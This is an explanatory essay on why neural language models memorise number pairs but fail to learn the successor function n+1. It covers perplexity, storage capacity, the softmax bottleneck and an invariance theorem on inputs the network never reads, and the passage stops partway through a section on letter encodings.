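# Why neural language models memorise number pairs but fail to learn n+1

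## The n+1 experiment and how to read it

The successor function, or increment function, takes a whole number n to n+1. A neural language model, a program that learns from example text to predict what comes next, can memorise pairs such as "41 42" and "43 44" perfectly without learning this function, and so do no better than chance at predicting what follows 42. Demeter and Downey (2020), in *Just Add Functions*, found this with a small network that stored up to about 100,000 such pairs without an error. Its predictions for pairs missing from its training data were about as accurate as random guesses.

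This seems odd to people because they see the digits in "42" and know that 43 comes next. The network received each number as a single symbol, with no digits and no place on a number line. Its task was more like being told that "ladder" follows "piano" and "cloud" follows "engine", then being asked what follows "ladder". The right answer is "engine", but the two pairs give no way to work that out.

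### How a recurrent language model predicts a number

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single digit, or a whole number such as "1066". Demeter and Downey's network worked with whole-number tokens, which have nothing in them to show their digits or their size. (Their paper describes the integers only as "represented as strings", which could suggest digits. But they also tried ready-made vectors, one per number, and they drew a conclusion about vocabularies of tens of thousands of symbols. Both make sense only if each number is one token.)

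*RNNs and LSTMs*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), explains that a model of this type receives each token as a one-hot encoding. This is a list with one place for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the given token's place and 0 everywhere else. In a vocabulary of 100 numbers, the lists for 41 and 42 differ in exactly two places, and so do the lists for 41 and 97. The model multiplies the list by an embedding matrix, which selects one column of the matrix. That column is the token's embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents the token inside the model. Its values are usually random before training.

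A recurrent network then combines the embedding *e* with its hidden state *h*, the vector left over from earlier tokens. In the simplest version, the new hidden state is *g*(*Uh* + *We*), where *U* and *W* are matrices of learned weights and *g* is a fixed non-linear function. The long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a refinement for long texts that carries a second vector alongside the hidden state. Learned gates control how much of that vector to erase, what to add to it and how much to pass on. This machinery helps little with number pairs, because the model has received only one token of the pair when it predicts the second number. Unless information from an earlier pair carries over, its hidden state depends on that token alone.

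The output layer also has its own vector for each token. The model takes the dot product of each vector with the hidden state to get a score for that token, called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* (here the mathematical constant) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Every probability is above zero, and they sum to 1. Some models save space by using the same vectors for input and output, which are then called tied embeddings.

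During training, the model reads a token, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and incurs a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No step involves arithmetic on the numbers that the tokens represent. The model will learn to add one only if that is a good way to lower the loss and gradient descent finds it before another way.

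### Memorisation, generalisation and perplexity

A lookup table of the training pairs would also reduce the loss to zero. Researchers distinguish a table from a rule by testing on data kept out of training. *N-gram Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, gives an example of what can go wrong without such a test. A model that predicts each word from the previous three, trained on Shakespeare, generated the line "It cannot be but so", which sounds like Shakespeare because it is copied from *King John*. Only seven words follow "It cannot be" in his works, so the model had few alternatives to the original.

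A model has memorised number pairs when it answers correctly on the training pairs but not on pairs held out of training. It has generalised when it answers correctly on the held-out pairs. Neither definition specifies how the model arrives at its answers.

Demeter and Downey measured success by perplexity, the usual yardstick for language models. Take the probability that the model gave to each correct token, multiply these together, and take the inverse of their geometric mean:

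perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(−1/*t*)

Suppose a model gives the correct second numbers in three held-out pairs probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64, its inverse is 64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had guessed each time among four equally likely options. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1 has a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible. A model that spreads its probability evenly over N tokens gives the correct one 1/N every time, so its perplexity is exactly N, whatever the correct tokens are. The textbook works through this case for a toy language of three colour words, where the perplexity is 3.

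Perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the three probabilities are changed to 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 10.7, even though the model assigned a high probability to the right answer in two of the three cases. This property helps in interpreting the n+1 results, but it is also a reason to treat them with some care.

The base-2 logarithm of perplexity gives the same information in bits. A perplexity of 4 is 2 bits, which is as much uncertainty as two yes-or-no questions can resolve.

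### Why Demeter and Downey ran the test

By 2020 researchers had good evidence that language models predicted numbers badly. In *Numeracy for Language Models*, Spithourakis and Riedel (2018) trained LSTMs on two number-rich datasets, clinical records from the London Chest Hospital and paragraphs from scientific papers. Numerals made up only about 4% of the tokens in each, but more than 40% of the distinct tokens in the clinical records. With a plain softmax model, perplexity on the clinical records was 5.99 for words and 58,443.72 for numerals. Spithourakis and Riedel explain perplexity as the number of sides on a fair die, so predicting a word was like predicting the roll of a die with about six sides, and predicting a numeral was like predicting the roll of one with about 58,000. On the scientific papers, perplexity was 51.83 for words and 3,505,856.25 for numerals.

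Those values are so large partly because of how perplexity was calculated. The clinical model had a vocabulary of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, and any numeral outside it was replaced by a single "unknown numeral" symbol. Under ordinary perplexity, a model can score well by predicting that symbol without predicting a specific number, and perplexity on the clinical numerals was only 12.04. Spithourakis and Riedel therefore used an adjusted version, which divides the symbol's probability evenly among all the different numerals it replaces. The choice of architecture also inflated the figures. When they gave numerals and words separate softmaxes, adjusted perplexity on numerals fell to 495.95 for the clinical records and 550.98 for the scientific papers. The best design they tried on the clinical records, a mixture of several ways to generate a numeral, still had an adjusted perplexity of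 197.59 on numerals, compared with about 5 on words.

These models did learn something about size. In the clinical data, the numeral the plain model rated most likely had a median error of 22%, compared with 52% for always guessing the median of the training data. The model had learned to use context to estimate roughly how large a heart volume or an age should be, but it could not predict the exact number.

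Demeter, at Northwestern University, and Downey, at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, found the same gap in Wikipedia articles. On the smaller of their two collections, a standard LSTM had a perplexity of 92.0 over all tokens and 790.2 over numbers. They give the example of a sentence saying that William the Conqueror won the Battle of Hastings in 1066 and died in 1087. A reader who has forgotten the second date still expects a four-digit number that is no smaller than 1066 and probably not much larger. Language models had difficulty learning to make this kind of inference.

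It is hard to find out why from ordinary text, though. No rule leads from 1066 to 1087, so part of the perplexity is uncertainty that no model could remove. Many numbers are also rare, and a model can learn little about a token that appears only three times in its training data. A third possible cause is the softmax bottleneck, a limit that the size of the hidden state puts on how complicated a table of predictions the model can express. Demeter and Downey thought that numerical relations might well exceed this limit.

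The increment function removes most of these complications because each input fully determines its one correct answer. If a network cannot fit the training pairs, something like the bottleneck may be the cause. If it fits them but fails on the remaining pairs, the cause is something else.

### The experiment and its results

Demeter and Downey built synthetic data sets of consecutive integers in five sizes and trained a 100-dimensional LSTM on them, much smaller than the 650-dimensional LSTMs in their main experiments on Wikipedia text. They also tried taking the numbers' embeddings from GloVe, a published set of word vectors learned from a corpus of 6 billion tokens. In a separate variation, they added a micro-model, their name for a small explicit function that assigns probabilities within one class of tokens. All the figures are perplexities.

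| N | Held-out, LSTM | Held-out, with GloVe vectors | Held-out, with micro-model | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1 | 37.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 203.5 | 60.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,021.0 | 463.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,030.4 | no figure | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 100,109.4 | no figure | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper does not define N. The phrase "tens of thousands of examples" suggests that N is the size of the data set, and the held-out perplexities follow N so closely that the vocabulary must have contained about N numbers.

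Training scores are perfect at every size, so the models have memorised the pairs. Demeter and Downey take this to rule out the softmax bottleneck as the cause, since a network that reproduces the whole table can evidently express it. Dividing the plain LSTM's held-out score at each size by N gives 0.99, 1.02, 1.02, 1.003 and 1.001. A program that stored the training pairs and gave all N numbers equal probability on every other query would score 1.0 on the training pairs and exactly N on the held-out ones. The LSTM matches that program to within about 2% at every size.

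The small deviations from uniform guessing are probably noise. The 99.1 at N = 100 is slightly better and the other four figures are slightly worse, and Demeter and Downey report only one number per cell, with no spread over repeated runs.

A held-out perplexity near N rules out a network that is always confident in a wrong answer. Suppose N = 100 and the network always put 90% of its probability on a wrong number and split the remaining 10% equally among the other 99. The correct number would receive about 0.1%, and the held-out perplexity would be 990. For perplexity to stay near 100, the network's errors on held-out pairs must be mostly unconfident, or many correct answers must offset its confident errors.

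Perplexity alone cannot exclude that last possibility. Suppose a network puts 90% probability on the right number for one held-out pair in three, and 90% on a wrong number for the other two. Its perplexity at N = 100 would be about 103, which would look like pure chance in the table although the network had learned something substantial. Held-out accuracy would settle the matter, but Demeter and Downey give accuracy only for training. The full column of perplexities is evidence against this possibility. At N = 100,000, a network with the same confidence would have to be right about one time in six for its perplexity to equal N, and at each size in between it would need a different exact fraction. Five such coincidences are hard to believe. A network with nearly flat predictions explains all five figures without any coincidence, and it agrees with Demeter and Downey's own conclusion that the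 LSTM cannot generalise to unseen pairs.

### What the GloVe vectors and the micro-model added

The GloVe column shows a real but modest improvement. The textbook chapter on n-gram models points out that perplexities are comparable only between models with identical vocabularies, so the fair comparison is within each row. Picking one number out of 100 takes 6.6 bits, and the GloVe vectors reduced the uncertainty by 1.4 bits compared with the plain LSTM. The reduction was 1.8 bits out of 7.6 at N = 200, and 1.1 out of 10 at N = 1,000. At N = 1,000, this is equivalent to ruling out more than half of the candidates and guessing among the remaining 463. Ordinary text evidently leaves some trace of numerical order in the vectors, enough to indicate roughly where the answer probably lies but far from enough to identify it as n+1.

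The paper does not explain why the column stops at 1,000. A likely reason is that GloVe's vocabulary contains too few numerals. Spithourakis and Riedel counted only 15,164 among its 400,000 entries, far too few to cover a run of 100,000 integers. That might just be enough for a run of 10,000 if they were all the right numerals, but prices, decimals and years take up part of the list.

The micro-model's scores of 1.0 are the least surprising in the table. For numbers, a micro-model can start from the difference between two tokens' values. With the subtraction built in, it only has to learn from the data that the difference is always 1. Its scores do show that the held-out pairs were answerable, because a system with the right built-in assumption gets every one of them right from the same training data.

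### What the paper leaves unstated

Demeter and Downey cover the increment test in one paragraph and a table, as a side investigation in a paper on another topic. The settings they list, such as convergence within 20 passes over the data, are for the experiments on text. They don't report several choices that affect how to interpret the table.

The largest gap in the paper is that Demeter and Downey do not say how many pairs they held out, or whether they picked them at random or took a block from one end. The number of held-out pairs affects both how noisy the perplexities are and how well a learner could do without arithmetic. Every number has only one predecessor, so a number that was an answer in training cannot be the answer to a held-out pair. If they held out 10 pairs of 100, eliminating the training answers would leave 10 candidates, and guessing uniformly among them would give a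 perplexity of 10. Uniform guessing over all N numbers is therefore a rather weak baseline. The LSTM did not beat it, and evidently did not use elimination either.

It is also unclear whether the network had to predict both numbers in each pair. Language models normally incur a loss at every position in the text, which here would include the first number. But if the pairs come in random order, the first number is unpredictable, and the best possible perplexity on it is N. Averaged over both positions, a network that had memorised every pair would then have a training perplexity of √N, which is 10 for the smallest data set, but the table gives 1.0. So either the reported figures cover only the second number, or the pairs always came in the same order and the network learned that order too.

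It matters more whether the *loss* covered the first number. If the pair "42 43" is held out, 43 never occurs as a second number in training, because only 42 comes before it. If the network only had to predict second numbers, 43 was always a wrong answer, and training would have steadily pushed its probability down. *To See the Unseen* (2026) attributes part of the trouble that transformers, a later kind of network, have with unfamiliar symbols to their having learned never to output a token that was never a correct answer in training. Such a network should score well above N, and Demeter and Downey's does not. Perhaps something kept the probability of the held-out answers from falling so far, such as a loss on the first number of each pair, where 43 is a correct answer because of "43 44". This is a guess from the figures, and Demeter and Downey's paper does not confirm it.

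Tied embeddings could have had a similar effect. A tied model uses the same vector for 43 as an input and as a possible output, so what it learns from "43 44" also changes how it scores 43 as an answer. An untied model has a separate output vector for 43, so this doesn't happen. Demeter and Downey do not say which design they used, or whether training updated the GloVe vectors or kept them fixed in the runs that used them.

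When training stopped also matters. Networks that keep training after fitting their data tend to grow more confident on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and confident errors raise perplexity. The training and held-out columns may come from the same point in training or from different points. If training ended soon after the network fitted the pairs, the experiment also does not show whether a much longer run would have changed the outcome.

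These gaps don't undermine the basic finding that the LSTM memorised the pairs but did not learn the rule from them. Under every plausible combination of settings, a network that had learned to add one would have scored close to 1 on held-out pairs, and this one scored close to N. But the gaps limit what readers can infer from the exact scores and from their being close to N rather than far above it.

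### Two kinds of unseen number

A number pair can be new to a model in two quite different ways, and this ambiguity affects every later experiment on the subject.

Suppose training covers the numbers from 1 to 100 but leaves out the pair "42 43". Both numbers still appear in training, 42 as the answer to 41 and 43 as the number before 44. Asking the model what follows 42 tests it on a held-out number inside the trained range, where it has to fill a gap between examples. Asking what follows 250 tests it beyond that range. Neither 250 nor 251 appears in training, so the model has to apply the rule where it has no examples.

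A child who has learned to count passes both tests. A learner that has fitted a smooth curve through its examples may do very well on the first and badly on the second, just as a straight line drawn through a child's heights at ages five to ten predicts far too great a height at forty. The second test is barely possible to set when each number is a single token. If the vocabulary has no token for 251, the model cannot produce that answer. If the token exists but never occurred in training, its embedding either keeps its random initial values or has been changed only by training that treated the token as a wrong answer.

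Some researchers count only the harder test as real competence. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, Ni (2026) uses the term "procedural grounding" for a model's ability to carry out arithmetic according to its mathematical definition, including on inputs longer or larger than any in the training data. By that standard, a model that answers correctly for every held-out number between 1 and 100 but fails at 101 has learned only part of the successor function, though that is still much more than Demeter and Downey's LSTM learned.

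Their phrase "unseen pairs" suggests the easier test, inside the range. They do not describe the split, so they may have held out a block of numbers at the top of the range. The table would then record failure on a test much closer to the harder one. A random split is more common and is the more natural reading. It would also make the result more striking, because the network would have failed despite having examples on either side of every gap.

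The result is also specific to its network. In 2020 an LSTM was a standard choice but no longer the strongest, and Demeter and Downey say they chose theirs because it was popular and fast to train. The network in the increment test had 100 dimensions, and its plain form was trained from scratch on number pairs only. Present models differ from it in size, architecture, how they split numbers into tokens and how much text they were trained on, so the table is no guide to what they can do. A model from October 2026 gives a very different result. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a transformer with 300 million parameters on synthetic sequences that contained no human language. It processes text one byte at a time, so it receives each digit separately. Given a run of numerals counting up from 2 towards 99,999, with its weights frozen, it predicts the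 next numeral exactly by the time the count reaches three digits, or four where the increment carries, or five where it has to carry across a string of nines.

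## Whether the model lacked capacity

Demeter and Downey's LSTM had enough capacity for the task, even though it had 100 dimensions and had to handle up to 100,000 numbers. Its weights had room to store the pairs, its output layer could express the right predictions, and some setting of its weights computes n+1 for every number, including the ones left out of training.

### Room to store the pairs

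Storage is the easiest to check, because it comes down to counting bits. Picking one number out of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so a table with an answer for each of 100,000 numbers takes about 1.7 million bits. A 100-dimensional model with separate input and output tables has 10 million weights in each, and a recurrent layer adds only about 80,000. Each pair therefore has roughly 200 weights to itself and needs to keep 16.6 bits in them, about a twelfth of a bit per weight. For smaller N the need per weight is lower still. (Demeter and Downey make no such count. It follows from the sizes they give, and tied embeddings would halve the number of weights.)

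Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a weight can hold in practice by training small transformers on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no pattern, so a model that predicts them better than chance must have stored them. As the researchers enlarged the data set, the amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

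Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites both the 3.6 figure and an earlier one of about 2 bits per weight, which Allen-Zhu and Li derived from made-up facts. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found only 0.785 bits per weight in two-layer transformers trained on random labels. All three estimates come from transformers rather than LSTMs, and they depend on how well the models were trained. But even at the lowest estimate, Demeter and Downey's largest model would have room for almost 16 million bits, more than nine times what the table needs.

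By 2020, researchers also knew that a network can store a table with no rule behind it. Zhang and colleagues had shown in 2017 that deep networks can fit randomly assigned labels.

A model with enough capacity can still have difficulty memorising. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a transformer with 701,000 weights to add pairs of seven-digit binary numbers, using 12,288 of the 16,384 possible sums. It learned in under 50 passes through the data and did almost equally well on the sums it had not seen. As a control, they kept the same inputs and replaced every answer with eight random binary digits. After 1,000 passes, the model reproduced only 87.8% of the training answers, and its accuracy on the others never rose. The random answers amount to about 98,000 bits, or 0.14 bits per weight, which is well below all the estimated capacity limits.

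Maltoni and Ferrara blame the fact that similar inputs had unrelated outputs. Two of their sums could differ in one binary digit yet need completely different answers. Whole-number tokens don't cause this problem, because no pair starts out more alike than any other. This may be why the LSTM stored its table so easily.

### The limit on what an output layer can express

A network with plenty of storage may still be unable to produce certain sets of predictions. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) shows why with a short argument from linear algebra.

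Suppose the hidden state has *d* dimensions. Write *h*(x) for the hidden state after context x, and *w*(y) for the output vector of token y. The logit of y is their dot product:

logit(x, y) = *h*₁(x) *w*₁(y) + *h*₂(x) *w*₂(y) + … + *h*_d(x) *w*_d(y)

The logits form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The first term of the sum adds the list of values *w*₁(y) to every row, multiplied by a number that depends on the row. The other terms do the same with their own lists, so every row is a mixture of the same *d* lists. The rank of a table is the smallest number of lists from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding, so the logits have a rank of at most *d*.

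Softmax can raise the rank of the table by at most one. The logarithm of a probability is the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total, which is the same for every entry in a row. Each row of log-probabilities is therefore a row of logits minus a multiple of a row of ones, so the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most *d* + 1. If the true table has a higher rank, no weights can reproduce it exactly, however powerful the rest of the network is. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

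Yang and colleagues suspected that ordinary language has a very high rank, because what can follow a word depends heavily on context, but they admitted that they could not prove it. Their main evidence was that averaging several softmaxes, which removes the cap on rank, lowered the perplexity of a strong LSTM from 57.3 to 54.4 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test text, without adding weights.

### How n+1 escapes the limit

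At first sight the successor function is a hopeless case. Suppose the model ought to give 99.9% of its probability to the right successor and split the rest equally among all the other numbers. Each row of the table then has one high entry, in a column where no other row has one. No row is a mixture of the others, so the rank is N, and a model needs at least N − 1 dimensions to match the table. For 100,000 numbers that means 99,999 dimensions, and the LSTM had 100. (With only 100 numbers the limit would not bind at all, so among Demeter and Downey's data sets it could matter only from N = 200 upwards.)

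The LSTM nevertheless scored a perfect 1.0 in training. The loss depends only on the probability of the right answer, so the network does not have to split the remaining probability equally among the wrong answers. Two dimensions are enough for a perfect score when the split can be uneven.

Godey and Artzi (2026) prove this in *Lost in Backpropagation* using points on a circle. When their argument is applied to n+1, the output vectors of the N numbers are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. After the model reads n, its hidden state has length *a* and points in the direction of the vector for n+1. The logit of n+1 is then *a*, and the logit of any other number is *a* times the cosine of the angle between its vector and the vector for n+1. That cosine is always below 1 because the vectors point in different directions, so n+1 has the highest logit. Increasing *a* widens the lead and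 can bring the probability of n+1 arbitrarily close to 1.

But the score for n+1 is only slightly higher than the scores for its neighbours on the circle, by *a* × (1 − cos(2π/N)). For N = 10,000 the bracketed term is about 0.0000002, so the right answer reaches 99% probability only when the logits are around 27 million. For N = 100,000 the term is a hundred times smaller, and ordinary 32-bit arithmetic would round the best and second-best scores to the same number. The circle settles the question in principle, but no real LSTM could have worked this way at the larger sizes.

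A hidden state with 100 dimensions has far more room to separate the numbers. Suppose each number has an output vector of 100 entries, each +0.5 or −0.5 at random. Suppose also that after the model reads n, the hidden state is +0.4 wherever the vector for n+1 has a plus and −0.4 wherever it has a minus. All 100 products are then +0.2, and the logit of n+1 is 20. The signs of any other number agree with the hidden state only about half the time, so its logit is close to 0, with a typical deviation of 2. Even with 100,000 other numbers, n+1 gets about 99.8% of the probability. This gives a perplexity of 1.002, which the published table would show as 1.0.

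Values of this size are ordinary in a trained network. The construction doesn't use the order of the numbers, so it would work equally well if the successors were replaced with a shuffled list of answers. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves a much more general result of the same kind. Even with a random output table, a model can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of its most likely tokens.

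### What perfect training accuracy shows about text

Demeter and Downey also took the perfect training scores as evidence about ordinary text. They reasoned that a correct model of numbers must have a high rank, and that the LSTM had approximated a relationship with a rank in the tens of thousands. They concluded that the bottleneck is "not the limiting factor".

The LSTM had enough capacity to memorise the number pairs, but that doesn't show it had enough for text. Its table of log-probabilities never had a rank above 101, which was sufficient because each number had one right answer and the other probabilities didn't matter. In text they do matter. Many years could follow 1066 in the sentence about William the Conqueror, and a good model has to spread its probability over them in the right proportions. Memorising the pairs shows that a narrow output layer can produce sharp predictions,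 but not that it can produce every spread-out one.

The premise that correct numeric models have a high rank also needs qualifying. Suppose that the next year y in a text tends to lie near the last year x, following a bell curve (a Gaussian) of width *s*. Up to a constant, the log-probability of y is

−(y − x)² / 2*s*² = xy/*s*² − y²/2*s*² − x²/2*s*²

The last term does not depend on y, so it is constant along the row and softmax cancels it. That leaves two terms, one in xy and one in y². A hidden state (x, 1) and an output vector (y/*s*², −y²/2*s*²) produce exactly these logits. So two dimensions are enough for the rule "the next year is probably close to the last one", however many years the vocabulary contains.

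Demeter and Downey's own example uses a different rule, that a year in a text should be later than the one before it. They say this takes a rank at least as large as the number of distinct years, which is nearly right if the rule is strict. Suppose a model gives every later year the same probability and every other year the same much smaller one. Each row of its table steps up at a different place, and building all those steps takes about as many basic rows as there are years. A model that may blur the step needs fewer. Real text probably lies between the two cases. Demeter and Downey found that the gap between consecutive years in their corpora is sharply peaked at one year, and their micro-model for years is a mixture of bell curves, which does not reduce to two terms as a single curve does.

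Evidence from text in general also suggests that the bottleneck is not severe. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, collected about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia models, a family of open language models, and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a table of logits to these counts, limiting its rank to 2,560, the width of one of the models. The table matched the counts far more closely than even the largest fully trained Pythia model did, so the narrow output layer was evidently not what limited those models. Izzo cautions that the models made about 300 billion predictions in training, and that a table covering many more contexts might need a higher rank.

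So Demeter and Downey were probably right that the bottleneck is not the main reason for poor number prediction, but their increment test is weaker evidence for this than they suggest.

### Weights that compute n+1

A network that can store and express the pairs might still be unable to compute the rule. This is unlikely because recurrent networks are universal approximators, which means that a large enough one can match any reasonable function over a limited range as closely as desired. But the network might need far more than 100 dimensions to do so, so it's worth finding suitable weights directly.

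The 100 dimensions can be split into 50 pairs, each acting as a dial with one hand. Each dial has its own randomly chosen step size, and the vector for the number n shows where all 50 hands stand after n steps. Going from n to n+1 turns every hand by one more step. Each hand's turn is the same for every n, so a single fixed matrix can map any number's vector to the next.

Let the output vectors show the same dials. The score for n+1 is then the highest, because all 50 of its hands line up with the hidden state. For any other number the hands point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel out. If the scale is set so that the right answer has a logit of 20, the other logits again lie around 0 with a typical deviation of about 2, and n+1 again gets about 99.8% of the probability among 100,000 numbers. The gates and squashing functions of an LSTM bend these values slightly, but not enough to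 matter if the hidden state is kept small. (The circle of the earlier proof is the same device with a single dial, which is why its margins were so thin.)

With these weights the network would predict 43 after 42 whether or not it had trained on that pair. Its perplexity on the training pairs would be about 1.0, the same as with the coin-toss arrangement, so the training data do not favour either solution. Both fit in the same 100-dimensional network, but Demeter and Downey's LSTM learned something that behaved like the coin tosses.

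The output layer may have kept training from reaching the better solution. Recent work on the softmax bottleneck considers this kind of problem, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a limit on both expression and training. Gradient descent starts with a correction for the score of every token in the vocabulary, but the output layer compresses those corrections into *d* dimensions before they reach the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that this compression removes 95 to 99% of the size of the correction in five families of language models.

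They also built a task that makes the damage easy to see. Each text in their artificial language repeats one randomly chosen symbol, so a model only has to copy the previous token. Their 576-dimensional transformer learned this with small vocabularies but had more trouble as the vocabulary grew. With 131,072 symbols, it failed at every learning rate they tried, although each symbol appeared about 300 times in training and weights that solve the task certainly exist.

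Godey and Artzi's result is a reason not to assume that gradient descent will find whatever a network can express, but it doesn't explain the n+1 result. Their model failed on the language it was trained on. The LSTM fitted its training pairs perfectly even in the largest test, where it had about 1,000 tokens per dimension, over four times as many as their model.

### Whether a smaller network would have learned the rule

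If anything, the LSTM seems to have had too much capacity. A network too small to store the table would need a shorter description of the data, and n+1 looks like the shortest. Morris and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on real text instead of random strings. Performance on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded what the model could store. They suggest that a model that can no longer memorise individual examples has to share information between them.

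Song and Ye trained small transformers of different sizes on division modulo a prime number, a form of clock arithmetic, with each number represented as a single token. They trained on half of the possible divisions and tested on the other half. The larger models memorised the training half first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. The smaller ones generalised straight away, even when they had enough capacity to memorise. Song and Ye argue that small networks memorise so slowly that they learn the general solution first. By comparing the speeds of memorising and generalising, they could predict fairly well the model size at which the delay appears. The size at which a model can store the division table was not a good predictor.

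These results are unlikely to carry over to n+1. A network that computes n+1 has to store where each token belongs in the order, because the tokens themselves don't indicate it. There are 100,000! (100,000 × 99,999 × … × 1) ways to order 100,000 tokens, so specifying one order takes about 1.5 million bits. A full table of successors also takes about 1.5 million bits, given that no answer occurs twice. (The earlier figure of 1.7 million ignored this.) With whole-number tokens, the rule therefore saves no space over the table, and limited capacity doesn't favour learning it.

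For division modulo the prime 113, by contrast, storing the 6,328 answers in the training half as a table takes about 43,000 bits, while specifying the right order of the 113 symbols takes fewer than 800 bits. The rule is over fifty times more compact because each symbol appears in dozens of divisions and the same order works for all of them. In the n+1 data, each number has only one successor and one predecessor.

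The network would also have to be very small to run short of capacity. Each added number brings its own input and output vectors, so storage grows with the table. At Song and Ye's 0.785 bits per weight, the table for 100,000 numbers would stop fitting only if the vectors were cut to about ten dimensions. By the estimate of Morris and colleagues, they would have to be cut to about two.

There is little direct evidence, because Demeter and Downey tried only one size of network. A network with 8 units, trained on a list of counting numbers, still scored 0% when tested on generalisation. The most encouraging result for small networks comes from *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, in which Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024) trained simplified transformers to repeat a symbol and then tested them on symbols missing from the training data. Performance got worse as the embeddings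 grew. They prove that in very high dimensions the early steps of training do not help with an unseen symbol, because its random vector is almost at right angles to all the vectors used in training.

Vectors with only a few dimensions have to overlap, so some of what the network learns about one symbol also affects its answers for others. This helps with copying. If the vector for 42 partly resembles the one for 17, learning to answer 17 with 17 also pushes the network a little towards answering 42 with 42. In the n+1 task, learning to answer 17 with 18 pushes it towards answering 42 with 18, when the correct answer is 43.

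## Why training on some numbers says nothing about unseen ones

A network that gives each number its own input vector and a separate output vector can learn that 44 follows 43 without learning anything about what follows 42. We can see why in the simplest training format, where each pair is a separate text, the network reads the first number, and the loss measures only its prediction of the second.

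### The input vector of a number the network never reads

When the input is 43, the one-hot list multiplies every column of the embedding matrix except 43's by zero, so the loss on "43 44" does not depend on 42's column. Its gradient is therefore exactly zero, and gradient descent leaves the column unchanged.

Suppose the pair "42 43" is held out. The network then never reads 42 in training. It meets 42 only as the answer to 41, which trains 42's output vector. At the end of training, 42's input column still holds the random values it started with. (Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would move the column towards zero, but this adds no information about 42.)

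All numbers share the network's other weights, but a rule learned in those weights would still fail on 42, which training did not cover. Suppose training arranged the columns of the numbers it did cover in order, like the dials described earlier, so that one fixed matrix turned each column into the next. The column for 42 would still be random and out of place in that order, so multiplying it by the matrix would not give the column for 43.

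### The invariance theorem

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021) turn this observation into a theorem in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*. (A shorter version appeared in Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*.) They treat training and testing as a single function *L*(*D*, *w*), which gives the output for the input *w* after training on the data set *D*. They also take a transformation τ that turns each input into another input, for example by swapping two symbols. Applying τ to a data set changes every input this way and leaves the answers alone.

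The theorem has two conditions:

1. The transformation leaves the training data unchanged: τ(*D*) = *D*.
2. Transforming both the training data and the test input leaves the output unchanged: *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*).

It follows that *L*(*D*, τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*), so the trained model gives the same output for *w* and τ(*w*). The proof takes one line:

*L*(*D*, τ(*w*)) = *L*(τ(*D*), τ(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*)

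The first step uses condition 1 to replace *D* with τ(*D*), and the second step is condition 2.

For n+1, suppose the pairs "42 43" and "77 78" are held out, and let τ swap 42 and 77 as inputs. Neither number is an input in training, so the swap leaves the training pairs unchanged and condition 1 holds.

Condition 2 depends on how the network learns. Swapping two one-hot inputs has the same effect as swapping two columns of the embedding matrix. If the initial weights are independent random draws from one distribution, the matrix with swapped columns is as likely a starting point as the original. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that every step of gradient descent, with or without weight decay, preserves this correspondence, as does every step of Adam, a popular variant. Because the starting point is random, the two sides of condition 2 are equal in distribution, meaning that each possible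 output has the same probability on both sides.

A single trained network may well respond differently to 42 and 77, because their random columns differ. But over many runs from different starting points, networks answer 43 to 42 as often as they answer 43 to 77. Training therefore can't make them favour 43 for 42 and 78 for 77.

This limits held-out accuracy. Suppose *k* pairs are held out, and let *q*(y) be the fraction of runs in which the network answers y to an unread number. By the theorem, *q* is the same for all *k* unread numbers. The average number of correct held-out answers per run is then the sum of *q*(y) over the *k* right answers. The right answers are all different, so this sum is at most 1, and the network gets at most one held-out pair right on average, however large *k* is. By similar reasoning about probabilities, the held-out perplexity, taken as a geometric mean over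 runs, is at least *k*.

A network could reach this limit by elimination, as described earlier, so the theorem alone does not explain why Demeter and Downey's LSTM scored no better than N. When only one pair is held out, the limit is 1, so the theorem does not rule out a correct answer.

### How much depends on the encoding

Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested their theorem on a different problem, telling whether the two letters of a word match. They trained networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random words with two different letters, then had the networks rate words such as YY and YZ. They ran each test 40 times for each of three letter encodings.

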